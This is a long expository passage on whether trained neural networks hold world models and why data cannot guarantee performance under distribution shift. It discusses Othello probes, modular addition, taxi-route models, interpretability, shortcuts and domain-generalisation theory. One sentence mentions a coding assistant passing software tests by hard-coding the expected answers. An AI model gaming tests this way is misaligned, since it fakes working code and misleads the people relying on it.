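Lean does come with a large store of hand-built knowledge, a library of more than 200,000 theorems that volunteers have written and AI systems use constantly. The library is far smaller than Cyc, and it works because mathematical definitions are exact and theorems have no unstated exceptions, so it is weak evidence that anyone could do the same for common sense. Networks also don't always need a checker. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, which people then marked.

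A checker contributes something narrower than the explicit knowledge that Marcus and Zhang Bo want. Anyone can confirm by multiplying that 8,051 is 83 × 97, whether the person who proposed it reasoned, guessed or looked it up. Similarly, a Lean proof is explicit, and a patient reader can follow why the theorem is true. The builders can trust the proof, but they can't learn from it how the network came to try those steps or which problems the network will fail on next.

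A checker also verifies only what people have managed to state. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who forgets this can get a valid proof of a theorem they didn't mean. Software tests are weaker still, because they try only some inputs, and a coding assistant can pass them by writing the expected answers into the program. No checker exists for many of the questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to take a job or how to settle a quarrel.

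## Do trained networks hold knowledge that nobody wrote in?

Since a proof checker can't show how a network arrived at its answer, researchers have to look inside the network to find out what it has learned. Some critics expect them to find only surface statistics, a long list of what tends to go with what, and nothing about the process that produced the data. The weights are hard to read directly, so researchers usually study the activations, the numbers a network calculates at each layer for a given input.

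Evidence that a network holds a fact comes in three grades:

1. Researchers can read the fact out of the activations.
2. When researchers change the activations so that a different fact can be read out, the network's behaviour changes to match.
3. The network uses the fact consistently, in every task where it matters.

The first grade is weak by itself, because information can be present in a network without affecting anything the network does.

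### A board behind a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network saw each game only as a list of squares, written as 60 arbitrary tokens, with no information that there was a board or which squares were neighbours. On new games, its first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Another network was trained on data that left out all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so memorised games can't explain the result.

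The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that classifies each square as empty, black or white from the activations. At the best layer, it misclassified about 1.7% of squares. A list of moves already determines the board, so a powerful probe might have computed the position itself. To check this, Li and colleagues also trained a probe on the same layer of a network with random weights, which misclassified about 26% of squares. Most of the information the first probe used must therefore have come from the network's training.

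For the second grade of evidence, they changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different state for one square, then let the network continue from there. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. Over 1,000 positions, the network's new predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. For another 1,000 altered boards that could never occur in a real game, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. No training game could have contained those boards, so the network was using its record of the board to work out the legal moves.

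A simpler probe, which only took a weighted sum of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained that the probe made these errors because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and the colour this corresponds to switches with every move. A weighted sum works well when the probe classifies discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout from all of them with up to 99% accuracy.

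### Addition by turning a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where counting restarts at 0 after 112, and worked out the network's entire method. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly memorised those but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

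The method is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Each hour is a turn of 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These add up to 420°, which is a full circle plus 60°, the position of 2.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which locate a point on a circle. For 9 these are 0 and −1, and for 5 they are −0.87 and 0.5. Two identities from school trigonometry give the point for the sum:

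cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

That is the point at 60°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. The score is 1 for 2, 0.87 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is on the opposite side of the clock.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right one. The network widens this gap by using five circles. Adding 1 moves the point 14 places round the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places round the others. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5. An answer 1 too high scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, a total of about −2.

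Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. When they kept only the five circles in the network's output, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harming performance. When they instead removed the five circles from the signals the neurons pass to the output, the network did worse than random guessing.

The network has therefore learned a rule that works for every pair, including the 70% it never saw. However, each of the 113 numbers appeared in at least one training pair. Each number has its own input, so a number that never appeared would have no learned place on the circles, much like the untrained last digit in Marcus's copying test.

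A network can also follow a rule that people fail to recognise. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every possible frequency at once, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that this was an effect of the mathematical tool people had used to analyse them. Multiplication modulo a prime can be done by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 modulo 7. An analysis based on the exponents shows that the network uses only a few frequencies and its neurons form clear groups, because it adds exponents by rotation.

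Understanding how one network works doesn't necessarily explain how another does. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that different hyperparameters can lead networks to learn different mechanisms for the same sums. But rotation also appears outside toy networks. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles round as it rises, and add by manipulating it in a similar way.

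### Good directions from a bad map

These experiments refute the claim that trained networks never contain more than surface statistics. They don't show how often a network learns something so coherent, and two studies led by the computer scientist Keyon Vafa show that a network can make excellent predictions without having done so.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that making legal moves is weak evidence of knowing the state of a game. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the discs will still choose a legal move in over 99% of positions.

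Researchers trained transformers on routes through Manhattan between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The networks never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random wandering. All three gave valid directions at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. A probe could also read the current intersection from the networks' activations more than 90% of the time, so the networks passed a test of the first grade.

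If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the driver has the same options from there. The researchers therefore tested whether each network allowed the same continuations after both routes. They also replaced some turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour, and checked whether the network still gave a valid route. The table's first column of figures gives the score out of 100 on the same-corner test. The other columns give the percentage of valid routes at different chances of a detour at each turn.

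| Training routes | Same-corner test | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 5 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random wandering | 50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

The shortest routes averaged about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, around two-thirds of them would have no detour. Since only 69% stayed valid, a single detour seems to have been enough to invalidate most routes. The network's training data included almost no examples of a driver who had left the best route.

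Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. Even for the third network, the result had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors weren't just occasional random mistakes. Yet this network handled detours very well, which suggests that an incoherent map doesn't always make a network fragile.

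The third network also had by far the most data, so the number of its training routes might have helped as much as their variety. But variety probably mattered more, because the second network had 14 times as much text as the first, and many more weights, yet handled detours no better. The pattern was similar in Othello. The network that Li and colleagues trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced detours, while one they trained on championship games failed immediately.

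These failures don't contradict the theorems that capable agents must have world models, because those theorems assume that an agent succeeds under many shifts or at many goals.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, based their next test on the history of astronomy. Kepler could use the elliptical shape of a planet's orbit to predict the planet's position. Newton's law of gravitation explained why the orbit is an ellipse and also applied to other problems. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

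The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new systems. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. For five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

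This test may have been partly unfair, because a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit, so their positions reveal very little about their mass. But that doesn't explain formulas that leave out distance. The network had learned to continue orbits without learning anything like a general law of force.

Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples and checked whether two lists of moves that led to the same board got the same label. The transformer scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and a network with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71. When they trained another kind of network to reconstruct the board, it often made mistakes that left the set of legal moves correct. These results are good evidence of the second grade without the third, because they suggest that a network can hold a board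 that controls its moves, as Li and colleagues showed, but fail to use that board in a new task.

The result about orbits depended on how the researchers set up the training. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about two million kilometres wide, and gave every interval its own token. The tokens did not indicate which intervals were close together in space. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned this. Without accurate distances, it was unlikely to learn a force that depends on them.

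Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. What it learned depended on how many past positions it received. With a long stretch of them, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only the most recent ones, it calculated forces. Suppose a planet's coordinate was 1.00 and is now 1.10. Without any force it would next be 1.20, so if it is 1.19, a force has pulled it back by 0.01. A network given only the last two positions has to calculate that pull from where the planet is.

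The simplified data always used a sun of the same mass, so the problem was easier than the original. Still, the experiment shows that transformers can learn a Newtonian account without anyone writing in the law. People had to supply the assumption that the recent past is enough to determine what happens next.

### How a model adds and how it describes adding

It would be much easier to find out what a model has learned if we could just ask it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the total as roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

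But when someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. The model presumably learned this description from people's explanations of arithmetic, and learned its own method because that method reduced the loss. Training did not require the two to match, so the model's answer is poor evidence of what happened inside it. The answer isn't necessarily a lie, since the model may have no way to report its own calculation.

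The part of the internal method that combines a final 6 with a final 9 also became active for other kinds of question, such as working out the year a particular volume of a journal appeared. This is evidence of the third grade, though for a very small piece of knowledge.

When a model writes out the carrying in an arithmetic problem before it answers, the written steps become part of its input and can affect the result. To conclude that the model relied on those steps, researchers would still have to change them and see whether the answer changes.

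### How readable are large networks?

People found the rotation method by hand, in a network with one layer and one task. In larger networks, many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an early image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents the concepts with overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers would then have to separate these combinations before they could identify what the network had learned.

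In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, argued that this evidence had been misread. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* presents this as a working hypothesis, based on Cammarata's many months of studying neurons at Goodfire, an interpretability company. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

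Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to do unrelated things started with one job and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

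Other researchers were less impressed. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda, who had decoded the addition network, found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work inside. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without understanding the whole network, just as a reader can know every word in a book without following its argument. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

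In a later companion paper, Cammarata's colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 active neurons they tested in each layer of one model, and its loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed when allowed the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. So even if people could label every neuron correctly, explaining a single word would involve more neurons in larger models.

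In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests that both sides may be partly right. Linsefors expects overlapping storage in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too many errors. If so, information could be fairly well separated in the neurons but still overlap as it passes between them.

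The tools for untangling a network's knowledge have had mixed results. The most popular is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Potts's *Methodological disaster zone* cites a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. Nobody can yet read or correct a large model the way a person can a written rule, although the Othello experiment shows that such changes are possible in principle.

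### Can unreadable knowledge be understanding?

Beisbart's suggestion that AlphaFold 2 may understand protein folding raises the question of whether knowledge can count as understanding when nobody can read it.

A network may hold knowledge that people can't read, because understanding a subject usually shows in what someone can do with it. We can tell that a pupil understands addition if they can do new sums and recognise wrong answers, without examining their brain. The networks that multiply support this view. They followed the same rule before and after researchers found the right way to analyse it, so people's inability to read the rule was no evidence that the networks lacked one.

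Claude 3.5 Haiku can't explain how it adds, so if understanding includes being able to explain what one is doing, it falls short. Most cyclists do too, since few know that they begin a left turn by steering briefly to the right. Being unable to explain a skill is a real limitation, especially when someone else wants to learn it, but it doesn't show that the skill is a collection of coincidences.

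The third grade of evidence is a better standard because it requires the knowledge to still work when the question changes. By that standard, the addition network understands its narrow subject, but the network trained on shortest routes doesn't understand the streets of Manhattan, though a passenger might not notice without a detour. For large language models, the answer will differ by subject, and a high score on familiar questions won't be enough to show that a model understands one.

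People may gain little understanding from such a system. A biologist can rely on AlphaFold 2's predictions without knowing why a protein takes the shape it does. An equation is more useful for understanding, since anyone can check it and apply it to a new case. Beisbart cites Lemos and colleagues, who used machine learning to recover the law of gravitation and the masses of bodies in the solar system from observations. But Vafa and colleagues point out that Lemos and colleagues had first built Newton's laws of motion into the network.

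## Why data cannot guarantee performance in new conditions

The network trained on shortest routes through Manhattan gave good directions until a driver had to take a detour. Testing it on more routes of the same kind would not have exposed this weakness. The requirements for guaranteeing performance in new conditions depend on what changes.

### What can change

- The inputs can change while the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a clinic buys a new camera. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
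- The mix of groups can change. If half the mail were in other languages, the imaginary spam filter that was right on 98% of English mail and 70% of the rest would drop from 96.6% overall to 84%, though it would be no worse on either group.
- The relation of input to answer can change, as it did for the house-hunter's mortgage offers. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, calls this posterior drift.
- Familiar parts can appear in new combinations. The networks that failed on "jump twice" had seen "jump" alone and "twice" with other verbs.

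A change in the mix of groups is the easiest to handle, because a developer who knows the error rate for each group can calculate the new overall error rate. If the relation between inputs and outputs changes, a rule that used to be perfect becomes wrong, and the developer can't detect this from the inputs alone. New combinations require an assumption about how the parts fit together, for example that one verb behaves like another.

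### Cows, camels and shortcuts

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and the training pictures contain equal numbers of each. Most cows are on grass and most camels on sand, so the background gives the right answer 95% of the time. The animal's shape gives the right answer 90% of the time, because some animals are partly hidden. Training reduces error, so the network learns to rely more on the background than on the shape.

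The network could use both features, but this wouldn't help much. If the two features' errors are independent, the background is right and the shape wrong in 9.5% of pictures, and the reverse is true in 4.5%, so the best policy is still to follow the background whenever they disagree. A held-out test would confirm an accuracy of 95%, and more pictures from the same source would only make that estimate more precise.

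Now someone uses the network in a place where cows often stand on beaches and camels live in grassy parks, so the background agrees with the label only 20% of the time. A rule based on the background is then 20% accurate, much worse than tossing a coin, while a rule based on shape is still 90% accurate.

The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in training but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail in more challenging conditions. In one example, a network seemed to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals. Animals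 take shortcuts too, as when rats that seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by colour were using the smell of the paint.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so the network could sort the pictures by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule. More pictures don't necessarily help, because they can contain the same pattern. Cows spend most of their time on grass, for example, so most new photos of cows would show grass too.

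### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

Any learner has to go beyond its examples, and the no-free-lunch theorem concerns what happens if every possible set of answers is equally likely. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner has seen six of them with their answers. The other two answers can be filled in four ways. Whatever the learner guesses, it will get an average of one of the two right across those four possibilities, which is no better than chance. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the general result that every algorithm has an average error of (K − 1)/K on unseen inputs when there are K possible answers, which is 50% for two answers and 90% for ten.

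The theorem allows one learning method to be better than another in practice, because it averages over all possible sets of answers, and nearly all of them have no pattern. For example, fewer than one in a thousand long strings of binary digits can be compressed by more than ten digits. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem's practical relevance depends on how well a learner's inductive bias suits real problems. A preference for simple patterns is enough if the real patterns are simple. The theorem applies equally to a symbolic program that generalises from the same six answers, so it isn't a special objection to deep learning.

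The theorem does establish that examples alone never justify a prediction about an unseen case. Some assumption has to connect the examples to that case, and a general preference for simplicity may be the wrong assumption for recognising cows. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that misleading correlations are often simpler to detect than the feature people care about. A large green area, for example, is easier to detect than the shape of a cow.

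### A bound on the error in a new setting

If the old and new settings have something in common, it is possible to prove more. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on the error of a yes-or-no rule in a new setting. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow, it is

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + d + λ.

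The number d measures how much the two settings differ. Two rules that the learner could have chosen may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and d is the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair of rules. The number λ is the sum of the error rates, in the two settings, of the single rule that does best across both.

Suppose the learner can choose only between the background rule and the shape rule. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 14% of the old pictures and 74% of the new ones, so d is 0.60. The shape rule has the lower combined error, 0.10 in each setting, so λ is 0.20. For the background rule, the bound is 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.85, close to its true error of 0.80. For the shape rule, the bound is 0.90, but the true error is 0.10. The bound is correct for both rules, but a developer who chose the rule with the lower bound would choose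 the background rule, which does worse on the new pictures.

A developer can estimate d without labels for the new pictures by running both rules on them and counting disagreements, but estimating λ requires labels. The rules disagree on 74% of the new pictures. Exactly one rule is wrong on each of these, and the developer cannot tell which without a label. On the other 26%, both could be right or both wrong. If each rule were wrong on half of the disagreements and both were wrong on everything else, each would have an error of 0.63. Then λ would be 0.68 and the bound for the background rule would be 1.33, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The unlabelled pictures could be the same whether or not the rules made these errors.

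A developer can't know λ without either labels from the new setting or an assumption about how the old answers relate to the new ones. Ben-David and colleagues observe that a developer with enough new labels to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need to adapt the old rule. In experiments on Amazon reviews, they ignored λ because they expected words of praise and complaint to mean much the same whatever the product. This assumption was reasonable, but it came from knowing how people write reviews. As the theory suggests, rules trained on reviews less like clothing reviews made more errors on clothing.

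The analysis suggests ignoring the old data completely once there are about 3,130 labelled examples from the new setting, even if the supply of old data is unlimited. This figure applies to settings that differ about as much as those in the review experiments.

### Same test score, different behaviour

The background rule was more accurate than the shape rule in training, so every well-trained network would have the same fault. But if both rules had been right 95% of the time, a network might have relied on either one, depending on accidents such as its random starting weights.

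D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training method underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on the usual test. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures, by training it further with different seeds and ways of setting the starting weights. They then ran stress tests, which check how a network behaves in conditions the usual test leaves out. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

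| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on the ordinary test poorly predicted its score on altered pictures, and its score on one kind of alteration poorly predicted its score on another. BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 under every alteration, but its copies still differed. The copies differed much less on pictures with unusual settings, so the size of the problem depends on how the pictures change.

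In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found a wider spread with BERT, an early transformer for language. They trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On the usual test, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%. Many copies seem to have relied on a shortcut, judging that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the other one.

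The same thing can happen in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on the usual test. Two copies gave probabilities that matched the true rates of disease about equally well on the four familiar types of camera, but on the new type, one copy's probabilities matched much better than the other's. A hospital that picked a copy by its test score would not have known how well it would work with the new camera.

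These results are partly encouraging, because they show that a network can sometimes behave better in new conditions without losing accuracy in the old ones. Developers can train several copies and pick one that passes the stress tests. But they must think of the right tests, and passing a test on pixelated pictures is little evidence that a network can handle changes in contrast.

### Looking for relations that stay the same

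Developers can also use the differences within their training data. People usually collect examples from several places or at several times, then shuffle them together. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that shuffling destroys useful information. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures are on grass, and 90% of those in another country's are, the relation between grass and cows is unstable, and a learning algorithm should not rely on it.

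Invariant risk minimisation keeps data collected under different conditions separate and calls each collection an environment. It looks for features from which the same prediction is best in every environment. Suppose there are equal numbers of cows and camels, and the background (grass for cows, sand for camels) indicates the right animal 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another. The best estimate of the probability of "cow" given grass is then 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. No single prediction from the background is best in both, so the method should discard the background. If shape indicates the right animal 75% of the time in both countries, the method can keep it.

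Finding such features exactly is too hard for large networks, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty is positive if multiplying all the network's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in any one environment, because this means the network's predictions aren't the best ones for that environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this by training a network to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They gave a quarter of the pictures the wrong label and coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. A network trained in the ordinary way was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% in the test. Invariant risk minimisation gave up some accuracy in training, reaching 70.8%, but avoided most of the drop, with 66.9% in the test. The best possible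 score without using colour was 75%.

But a small change to the problem can defeat the practical version. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, considered two features, each equal to 1 or −1. One matches the label 90% of the time everywhere. The other matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% in the test. The ideal method ignores the unstable feature and has a test loss of 0.18. Ordinary training has a test loss of 0.28, and the practical version does worse than either, at 0.38. (All three give the same yes-or-no answers, so they differ only in how confident those answers are.)

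The practical version fails because it checks only the effect of multiplying all the outputs by the same number. Here it produces a mixture of about 0.625 times the stable feature plus 0.33 times the unstable one. By an algebraic coincidence, this mixture passes the check no matter how often the unstable feature is right, so even infinitely many training environments wouldn't reveal the mistake.

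*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) identifies a different problem, which also affects the ideal method. In the paper's simplest model, the method is guaranteed to find the stable features only if there are more training environments than unstable features. If backgrounds vary in a hundred independent ways, a developer would need pictures from at least 101 places. For more complicated data, the paper proves that a network can nearly satisfy the method's practical objective and still act like an ordinarily trained one wherever conditions differ enough from training, which is the situation the method was meant to handle.

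Results on real pictures have also been disappointing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared many methods for handling new settings and found that none beat ordinary training by a significant margin under equal conditions. In *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024), ordinary training averaged 62.0% across five datasets and invariant risk minimisation 60.1%. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that forcing a network to ignore unstable relations can do harm when the new setting isn't really different. Researchers were still developing variants in 2025, but so far the idea has helped more to explain the problem than to solve it.

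Even a perfect method of this kind would have to assume that a relation that has held in every setting so far will hold in the next. The pictures can't guarantee this. If every country in the collection kept its cows on grass, grass would look like as stable a sign of a cow as the animal's shape.

### Why physical laws extrapolate, and where they stop

The laws of physics are the best examples of relations that stay the same across settings, and Arjovsky and colleagues use them as a model. Newton's law of gravitation holds for a falling apple and for the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the Moon's acceleration should be about 1/3,600 of the apple's, or 0.0027 metres per second squared, which matches its observed orbit. A network that had only fitted a flexible curve to falling apples could not be relied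 on to predict the Moon's acceleration.

Newton's mechanics has limits too. It gives the momentum of a body as mv, its mass times its velocity, while Einstein's theory gives mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, about 30 kilometres a second, the two formulas differ by five parts in a billion. No experiment in Newton's time could have distinguished them, but at 90% of the speed of light the true momentum is 2.3 times Newton's figure. Both formulas fitted the available data equally well but gave very different results far outside it, as the sine and the polynomial did at x = 3.

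A written law also extrapolates to new conditions only as far as its assumptions hold there. Newton assumed, for example, that time passes at the same rate for everyone. He stated this assumption explicitly, but it was false, and people took two centuries to see that.

Still, people can read an explicit assumption and check it. Writing down the rule "green landscapes contain cows" doesn't make it more accurate, but anyone who read it would object at once. An engineer who uses the gas law PV = nRT knows that it ignores the space molecules take up and the forces between them, and so expects errors at high pressure. Pearl's causal diagrams also show assumptions about the effects of actions, so people can criticize them. Developers can build some explicit assumptions into a network's design, as they do with convolution, but nobody can write out every assumption that a large trained network depends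 on.

An example from D'Amour and colleagues shows both the weakness of explicit knowledge and its advantage. A standard model of an epidemic has two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. The rate is 0.25 a day both when β is 0.5 and D is 4 and when β is 0.3 and D is 20. Yet about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 53% with the second.

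The equations are completely explicit, but the early data still can't determine the forecast. The equations do show that the missing number is D, which doctors can estimate by following patients until they stop being infectious. A hospital could find that two copies of the retina network disagree on images from a new camera, but it would have no equation from which to work out what to measure next.

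## How well learned systems have handled unfamiliar problems

Nobody can guarantee how a network will perform in new conditions without assuming something about those conditions, but researchers can test it in them. They have done this with image networks for years and with language models more recently. The results from 2026 look very different from those of only a year earlier.

### A rebuilt test for image networks

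By 2019 researchers had compared image networks on the same ImageNet test photographs for almost ten years, so their methods might have come to suit only those pictures. To check this, Ben Recht, who helped prepare the alchemy speech, built a new test set with Roelofs and other colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the original source, that had been uploaded at around the same time as the old ones, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

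Every network did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, and that of AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 pictures, chance could account for only about one point of each drop.

The ranking of the networks hardly changed, though. The latest networks lost slightly less than the older ones, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If developers had been tailoring their methods to the old pictures, the latest networks should have lost the most, because their developers had the most old results to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new pictures were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of the photographs they had collected, the networks scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. An unintended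 difference between two collections made by the same procedure had therefore lowered the best network's score by 11 points.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from simple older methods to large networks, on pictures unlike those they were trained on. These included satellite pictures from later years and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. In most of the tests, a model's accuracy on familiar pictures closely predicted its accuracy on the new ones. Training for longer or on more data raised both together.

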